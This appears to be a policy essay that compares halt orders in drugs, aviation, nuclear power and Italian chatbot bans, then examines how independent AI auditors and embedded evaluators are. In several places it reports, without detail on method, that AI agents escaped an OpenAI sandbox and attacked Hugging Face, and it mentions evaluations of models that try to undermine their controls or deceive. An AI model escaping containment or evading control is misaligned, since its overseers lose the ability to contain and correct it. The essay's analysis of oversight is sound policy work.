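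A promise to pause is weaker still. Anthropic's original safety framework, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and needed nobody's permission to remove it, and the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

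The reasoning behind the change makes some sense. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gains a net $1 billion by avoiding an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If only one pauses, it loses $3 billion in business to the other, and if neither does, nothing changes. Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, because it gains $3 billion instead of $1 billion if the rival pauses and avoids a $3 billion loss if the rival continues. Both therefore continue, although both would prefer that both paused. A halt order covering both companies solves the problem, whereas a private agreement between them might expose them to an antitrust suit.

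OpenAI paused alone twice, which one would not expect from the example. The example leaves out what a company risks by continuing after a public failure, when customers, prosecutors and legislators are watching. That risk is highest just after an accident and lowest when only the company knows of a danger, which is also when a pause could do the most good.

A regulator can also make a voluntary pause binding. During the structured dialogue under Article 93 of the AI Act, a provider in the Act's top tier can offer the Commission commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If a developer offered to keep a model out of training until an outside evaluator had approved its sandbox, and the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could no longer legally restart training on its own judgment alone.

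## Halt orders in other industries and the case against them for AI

So far only AI companies have stopped the training of a frontier model, so evidence about the effects of halts ordered by an authority has to come mostly from drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. Italy has also issued two orders against chatbots, but both were based on privacy law.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its evidence and its plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). A hold is an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way.

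FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a drug trial on hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants. The agency can also impose a hold because the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks, so it can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. An official can impose the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The company must then answer every deficiency the agency identified. The agency reviews a complete answer within 30 days, and the trial can't resume until the agency agrees.

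When the FDA wrote these procedures into its rules in 1987, one commenter asked that most holds not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied that its reviewers had little time, because a trial could start 30 days after notice and the company could then change the trial significantly without warning. The agency normally has to discuss the problem with the company before imposing a hold, and it has found that these discussions resolve most potential holds.

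The FDA's position is much weaker once a product is on sale, as a case from July 2025 shows. After three patients who had received Sarepta's gene therapies died of liver failure, the FDA put several of the company's trials on hold, and Sarepta had to obey. The agency also asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop shipping Elevidys, which it had already approved. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later.

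### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. Eight days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing fixed the software.

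In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, a future fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The agency expected a fix by July 2019. If crashes rise in proportion to the number of planes, the roughly 390 in service by March had about a 2 percent chance of a crash in those seven months, which may be why waiting looked tolerable. But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. One of Boeing's test pilots had failed to react in time in a simulator, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

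A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Two days later the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", although China, Britain and several other countries had already grounded it. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. It also told them that a part from the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to switch on.

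The FAA grounded the plane that afternoon, 135 days after the first crash and 100 days after its own risk estimate. President Trump announced the decision (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). It came hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*).

The FAA could probably have acted earlier, because the law lets it issue an immediate order whenever it finds an emergency. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only "some similarities" between the crashes that warranted further investigation. An airline that ignored the order could have lost its operating certificate.

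The grounding lasted 20 months. Before lifting it, the FAA required four design changes, plus a sensor test and a readiness flight for each plane, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Airlines also needed approval for new pilot training. During the grounding, Boeing and the FAA also dealt with defects unrelated to the crashes, including wires too close together. Boeing found debris such as rags and tools in about half of the undelivered planes it inspected. The crashes and the grounding cost the company billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

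### Two nuclear plants

On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was told that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The agency acted because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely (NRC, 1988), not because it had found a fault in the reactor.

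The owner had to identify the causes and submit a restart plan. Two years later, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The second reactor did not restart until December 1989. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* attributes the delay to many other problems that the same poor management had caused.

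The NRC was much slower with Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2001 inspectors found cracked tubes in the lid of a similar reactor in South Carolina. In August the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March.

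In November, the agency's staff drafted a shutdown order that would have required FirstEnergy to demonstrate reasonable assurance of safety (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). The company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, take some other precautions and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted and dropped the order. On March 7, 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the reactor's steel lid. A lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold pressure, was keeping the cooling water in. The plant did not restart for two years.

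GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit agency, reported that the NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown for breaking the plant's leakage rules, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. The NRC had also relied on the company for part of its risk estimate. It put the yearly chance of a cracked tube causing a loss of coolant at 1 in 50, and multiplied that by FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. The result was about 1 in 18,500 a year, which was higher than the NRC generally accepted even though it left out corrosion.

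In *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) rejected similar criticism from the agency's inspector general, calling it hindsight and denying that the agency required absolute proof. The agency's experts had agreed unanimously that cracking posed no significant safety concern before February 16, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Meserve was right about the cracks, but the greater danger was corrosion, which the experts had not considered and which an earlier inspection would have found sooner.

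### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority acted much faster over ChatGPT than the FAA had over the 737 MAX. On March 20, 2023, a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the breach, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the lack of age checks. The authority didn't have to show that anyone had been hurt, because EU privacy law requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

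OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the authority published conditions for restoring the service, which covered privacy notices, users' rights over their data and age checks. OpenAI met the first of them and brought ChatGPT back on April 28. The conditions did not address what the model could do, so the episode is better evidence about procedure than about controlling a dangerous model.

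The authority moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run a copy.

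### Permission before acting and intervention afterwards

Prior permission means a company must give an authority the chance to object before it starts, while later intervention means the company may start and the authority steps in when a danger appears. Clinical trials need prior permission, which the FDA gives by not objecting for 30 days. Aircraft and reactors need permission too, but the 737 MAX and both nuclear plants already had it, so officials had to intervene in operations already under way.

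| Halt | Trigger | Time from warning to order | Who had to show what | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Risk to patients or missing information | Up to 30 days for a new trial | Company: risks are acceptable | FDA accepts the company's answers | Varies |
| 737 MAX | Similar crashes | 135 days | FAA: an emergency exists | Design changes, training and checks | 20 months |
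| Peach Bottom | Sleeping operators | 7 days | NRC: loss of reasonable assurance | Approved restart plan | More than 2 years |
| Davis-Besse | Probable cracks | Draft after about 16 weeks, never issued | NRC: a leak or a hazard | Repairs and NRC approval | 2 years, without the drafted order |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach and privacy violations | 10 days | OpenAI: compliance with privacy law | Published list | 29 days |
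| DeepSeek in Italy | Inadequate answers | 2 days after the first questions | DeepSeek: compliance with privacy law | Compliance with privacy law | No fixed end |

Requiring prior permission makes it easier for a regulator to halt a product, because the company has already handed over its evidence, a gap in that evidence is enough reason to refuse, and nobody depends on the product yet. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model might cause $100 billion in damage. If delaying its release costs $50 million, the delay is worth ordering once the chance of that damage exceeds 0.05 percent. If withdrawing it a year later would cost $2 billion, because hospitals and banks have built it into their work, the chance has to exceed 2 percent. That threshold is 40 times higher, and many more people will object to the withdrawal.

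The Italian cases suggest that a regulator can have some of this advantage without a permit system. As with clinical holds, the company has to show it is complying. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, which took 11 days, also fits the pattern.

Approving a product can also make a regulator complacent. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS, and its draft report found no violation by Boeing. A regulator has to admit its own mistake before it can withdraw a product it has certified.

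Under the clinical model, an AI developer would file its test results and containment plan before a risky training run or evaluation, and could proceed after 30 days unless an agency objected. The American AI Security Act, now before Congress, would apply a similar deadline, but only to releases. A filing before testing would have let officials ask about OpenAI's sandbox before its agents escaped, though they might not have spotted the weakness.

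### The case for a power to halt AI

The argument for halt authority begins with the claim that some harms cannot be undone. The 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes cannot be, nor could the spread of an engineered virus or the posting of stolen model weights online. The harms that AI agents have caused so far are easier to undo. Hugging Face could repair its systems, and a fine or damages could cover most of the cost. So the claim supports a power to halt for a narrow class of dangers rather than for every breach of an AI law.

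For those dangers, fines come too late. The NRC proposed a record $1.25 million fine over Peach Bottom in August 1988, more than 16 months after it had closed the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, almost 21 months after its order, and the company said it would appeal. The FDA says it uses holds against researchers who break its rules because other enforcement "may not be completed swiftly enough" to protect people in their trials. A late fine can still deter a company that expects it, but it deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

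Supporters also argue that developers under competitive pressure will not stop on their own. Companies often do carry on when stopping is expensive and the danger is uncertain, which is enough to support the argument. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes between the two crashes, and FirstEnergy asked to keep its reactor running until a convenient date. But the claim is false as an absolute, since OpenAI has paused twice and Boeing itself supplied the evidence that led the FAA to ground the MAX.

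The most doubtful premise is that a regulator can recognize the danger in time. NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the clogged air filters and the acid deposits on the reactor lid, but did not understand what they meant. The agency had also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less often. AI models change much faster than reactors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. It also advises against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and agility.

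Peach Bottom is a partial answer. The NRC did not need to find a fault in the reactor to order a shutdown, because sleeping operators were enough to show that the company was not in control of it. An AI regulator could likewise halt a developer's riskiest tests, without settling how dangerous the model is, when the developer learns from a victim that its agents have escaped. This makes the premise much easier to defend for failures of control that come to light, but it doesn't help with a model that only seems to be under control.

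### The case against it

Any regulator that stops models early will stop some safe ones. Suppose 1 in 100 new models is dangerous, and the regulator's test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The regulator will order an average of 5.85 halts per 100 models, and about 85 percent of them will be mistakes. If each halt costs $100 million, the regulator will prevent 0.9 disasters at a cost of $585 million, which is worth paying if a disaster would cost more than $650 million. Frequent mistakes are therefore a good objection to halting models over smaller harms, but not a decisive one when the danger is a catastrophe.

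Halt orders also harm users. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries during Italy's ChatGPT ban. They estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading the block rose, which probably contributed to the recovery. In drug regulation the harm can be much greater, because patients may die waiting for a treatment. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American rules introduced in 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without a matching gain in quality. Officials tend to err toward delay because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approved and seldom notices a useful one they delayed.

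A halt in one country may also give rivals abroad an advantage, depending on how long it lasts. A three-week halt to training would use up about 12 percent of a six-month lead, while a halt as long as the MAX grounding would last more than three times as long as the lead itself. The objection is serious for long halts and close races, particularly if the rival is a military adversary. It is weaker when the halt covers only one reckless practice, since the developer can keep working on everything else.

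Political misuse is harder to rule out. Trump's part in the MAX grounding did no harm, because the plane was unsafe, but a president who can announce a halt could also use that power against a company he dislikes. Critics of the export-control letter against Anthropic feared this. Politics can also prevent a halt. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the Davis-Besse decision was driven largely by a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve denied it, and the GAO could find no records to settle the matter.

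A regulator may also be unable to stop a company because it depends on that company too heavily. The FAA waited for Boeing's data, and the NRC used FirstEnergy's numbers. If a government ran its own cyber defenses on a developer's model, withdrawing the model would weaken the government too. The regulator would need its own evidence and a substitute for the model, which a stronger legal power would not provide.

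The remaining objection is that no order can recall weights that are already public, such as DeepSeek's. Supporters of halt authority can reply that this strengthens the case for review before weights are published. That reply is sound for future models, but in making it they concede that a power to intervene later is nearly useless against open ones. Review before publication would also subject developers of open models to delays that their foreign competitors might not face.

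### Limits on a halt order

Most proposals to meet these objections would limit the power to halt. Legislators could restrict it to a short list of triggers, as the FDA's rules do. For AI, these might include a loss of control over a model or a refusal to give inspectors information. A list would make political misuse easier to spot, but it can be too narrow. The Hugging Face attack, for example, did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. "Inadequate information" is probably the most useful trigger to copy from the FDA, because it covers dangers that legislators did not foresee.

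A halt order could also be short and subject to prompt review. Current nuclear rules offer a model for the review. A company can ask a presiding officer to set aside an order's immediate effect on the ground that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that the company must begin the challenge and present evidence, but the agency's staff ultimately bear the burden of proof. When the NRC proposed this procedure, it set short deadlines and expected the officer to decide most cases on written filings alone. An AI law could add an expiry date, so that a halt would lapse after 30 days unless the authority renewed it with better evidence. A halt lasting through the MAX investigation would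 have needed many renewals, but each would have required the FAA to explain what was still wrong.

Published conditions for resuming would also help. Italy gave OpenAI a list of what to do, and ChatGPT returned within weeks. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had no criteria for what it or the plant's owner should do after a shutdown, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*. The agency's eventual steps were sensible, but the owner could not have known them in advance. Conditions for an AI model are harder to write because nobody can yet specify a test that proves a model safe. An authority can still require something specific, such as a repaired sandbox that outside testers have failed to escape.

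International coordination would reduce the advantage that a halt gives foreign rivals. Aviation has the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which countries recognize each other's certificates if these meet common minimum standards. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, which let the plane fly again, used the treaty to provide for restrictions on foreign planes whose home authority did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative. No comparable treaty covers AI models, and the countries with the most advanced developers have little incentive to let each other inspect them.

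But regulators can help one another without agreeing in advance. China, Britain and dozens of other countries grounded the MAX without Boeing's data while the FAA was still defending it. For AI, a European order could put similar pressure on an American agency reluctant to stop an American company. It would work only if the European regulator had its own grounds to act and the company needed the European market.

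## What makes an auditor independent

A regulator can send in an outside auditor to get its own evidence about a developer, but the audit is of little use if the developer can shape the report. Whether the developer can do so depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope of the work, who may publish the findings, and who can punish a bad audit.

A developer that chooses its auditor can hire a lenient one and drop a strict one. If it also pays the auditor, next year's fee can depend on this year's findings. If it sets the scope, it can keep the auditor away from its worst problems, and if it can veto publication, it can suppress whatever the auditor still finds. The fifth control concerns the auditor's own incentives, since an auditor that nobody can fine or disqualify loses little by being careless.

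These controls matter even when the auditor is not corrupt. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot judge the client impartially, however honest they are. An experiment in India suggests that changing who hires and pays auditors can still achieve a great deal, which would be unlikely if involvement with the client were the only problem.

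### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. A court fixed the format, and the report goes to the state's pollution regulator, so the factories control neither the scope nor who reads the findings. The regulator can also disqualify auditors who file false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

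Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
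- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Each reading had a 20 percent chance of being retaken by a college, so an auditor who invented ten readings had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one retaken (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the checks were independent.

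Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors had reported that 7 percent exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

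The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. Some cheating continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings in the reformed group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

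Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator saved severe penalties for the worst cases, which also limited the effect of the extra inspections in Gujarat. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

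Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered by itself, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. The study's two years may also have been too short for auditors and backcheckers to start colluding.

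The old system is instructive for AI because more than a quarter of its readings were false even though it looked credible, with a fixed scope, mandatory reports to the state and a power to disqualify auditors.

### Enron's auditor and the credit-rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended heavily on Enron, the energy company it audited. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its business. Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million.

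Punishment was weak too. The profession largely policed itself, with the big firms reviewing one another, and a rival gave Andersen a favorable review within weeks of Enron's collapse. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects and investigates auditors, and fines them. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea. Listed companies therefore still choose and pay their auditors, and the PCAOB mainly strengthened the fifth control.

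That reform seems to have helped. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, because some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. But an overseer can also be compromised. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked PCAOB lists to learn which of its audits the inspectors would review.

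Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agency, and could go to another if they didn't like the rating. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Bad house-price forecasts could explain much of that without any bias. However, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

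In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to securities, instead of letting the banks choose them. The final law ordered a study instead.

### Evaluators who work by invitation

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly depend on the developer's consent. Donations fund METR, so developers do not control its salaries. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided the access and tokens (metered units of model use) for its work. A company that disliked the findings could withdraw both the access and the tokens.

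METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted confidential material, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They stand by their findings, praise the access they eventually got, and say that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Even honest evaluators may therefore soften a report so that developers keep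 inviting them.

Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in business, but they cause more trouble in AI evaluation because a fact that reveals how dangerous a model is may also be a trade secret.

Government institutes are more independent in two respects, since taxpayers pay them and the developer does not pick their staff. But their access can be just as voluntary. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in 2024 that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, under agreements the companies were free to refuse.

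### What the embedded evaluators received

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

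Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that by October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

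On November 16, the date on California's complaint, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. They have different jobs:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
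- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

OpenAI chose all four assessors. In many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's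 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Goodfire's role raises the same problem as Andersen's consulting. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI debug models and improve their alignment, so if it assessed those models, it would partly be assessing its own work. Apollo's agreement has a more encouraging term, which lets Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who know what Apollo could not check can judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

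*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Both judgments seem right. Employees may also have become more cautious about helping evaluators. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

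Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic chooses Faculty, pays it and has other business with its owner. Enron had similar ties to its auditor, Andersen, though nobody has accused Faculty of biasing a report. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would at least remove the payment problem.

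### Audits in state and federal law

When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, a developer must publish a redacted summary of each audit and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review. A developer therefore can't legally hide a bad result from the state, whereas some employers in New York City seem to have hidden theirs from the public. But the developer still hires the auditor, and the audit tests compliance with a safety framework that the developer wrote. The law penalizes large developers but not their auditors.

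Two California bills from 2025 addressed auditors. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register helps with the fifth control only if someone investigates the reports, and developers would still choose and pay their auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. The state could have revoked a body's designation. But a developer that can choose among competing certifiers has a strong incentive to pick the most lenient, and that certifier's approval would still have given it the legal defense.

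In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits as part of a national standard, with duties that vary by developer size. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency conduct reviews, and developers could not choose or dismiss the agency.

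The signatories of the White House Accord keep nearly all five controls because the text does not specify how an outside review should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between companies and evaluators without uniform rules.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can punish a bad audit |
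|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | Central pool | Court's rules | Report goes to the regulator | Regulator |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | METR and OpenAI | METR, after redactions | No dedicated body |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | No dedicated body |
| US government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer | Government |
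| White House Accord | Company | Company | Company, within shared standards | Not specified | No dedicated body |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | State law and the developer's framework | Developer publishes a summary; state gets the full report | No penalty for auditors in the law |

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues, a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), have proposed the most detailed fixes. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an audit firm, or the other way. An accreditation program would certify auditors by level and specialty, much as medicine does.

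The group would put a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB above the auditors. The nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give AI the fifth control, which every current arrangement between a developer and a private auditor lacks. The group is less definite about payment and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. Several people who wrote the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in more auditing and in its terms.

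As the Gujarat experiment suggests, developers could pay a levy into a fund instead of paying auditors directly. An overseer could manage the fund and assign auditors from the accredited list, and a developer could object to an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest. Assignments should probably last several years, because a new team would need months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

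### Too few auditors

People who can audit a frontier developer are certainly scarce, so critics can fairly ask who would do all this work. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people are working on human-level AI and fewer than 200 on AI safety. The second figure looks too low, since more than 200 researchers signed the evaluators' letter alone.

The number of auditors needed is not enormous, because the laws cover so few companies. If there were six developers and each annual audit took 20 people half a year, the work would occupy 60 full-time auditors. That is still far more work than Apollo's pilot, which took six people four months, or two person-years. AI cannot yet make up the difference. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said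 that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

A shortage of auditors also makes regulators less willing to punish them. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, and in 2005 American prosecutors deferred charges against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared losing another. An AI overseer with only three qualified auditors would hesitate to suspend one. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, which would let smaller specialist groups share an audit that none of them could manage alone. Legislators could also start by requiring audits of only the two or three most capable developers, then add others as more people qualify as auditors.

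### Audits as checklists

The other main objection is that mandatory audits become a matter of filling in forms. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something new. That should help, but it also makes a bad audit harder to punish, because it is harder to show that an auditor broke the rules when there was no fixed procedure to follow.

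The Gujarat audits already used standardized forms. They became much more accurate without anyone redesigning those forms, partly because someone went back and measured again. An AI overseer could have a second team repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests and interviews, but the developer would have to preserve the version the auditor tested, because models change so quickly.

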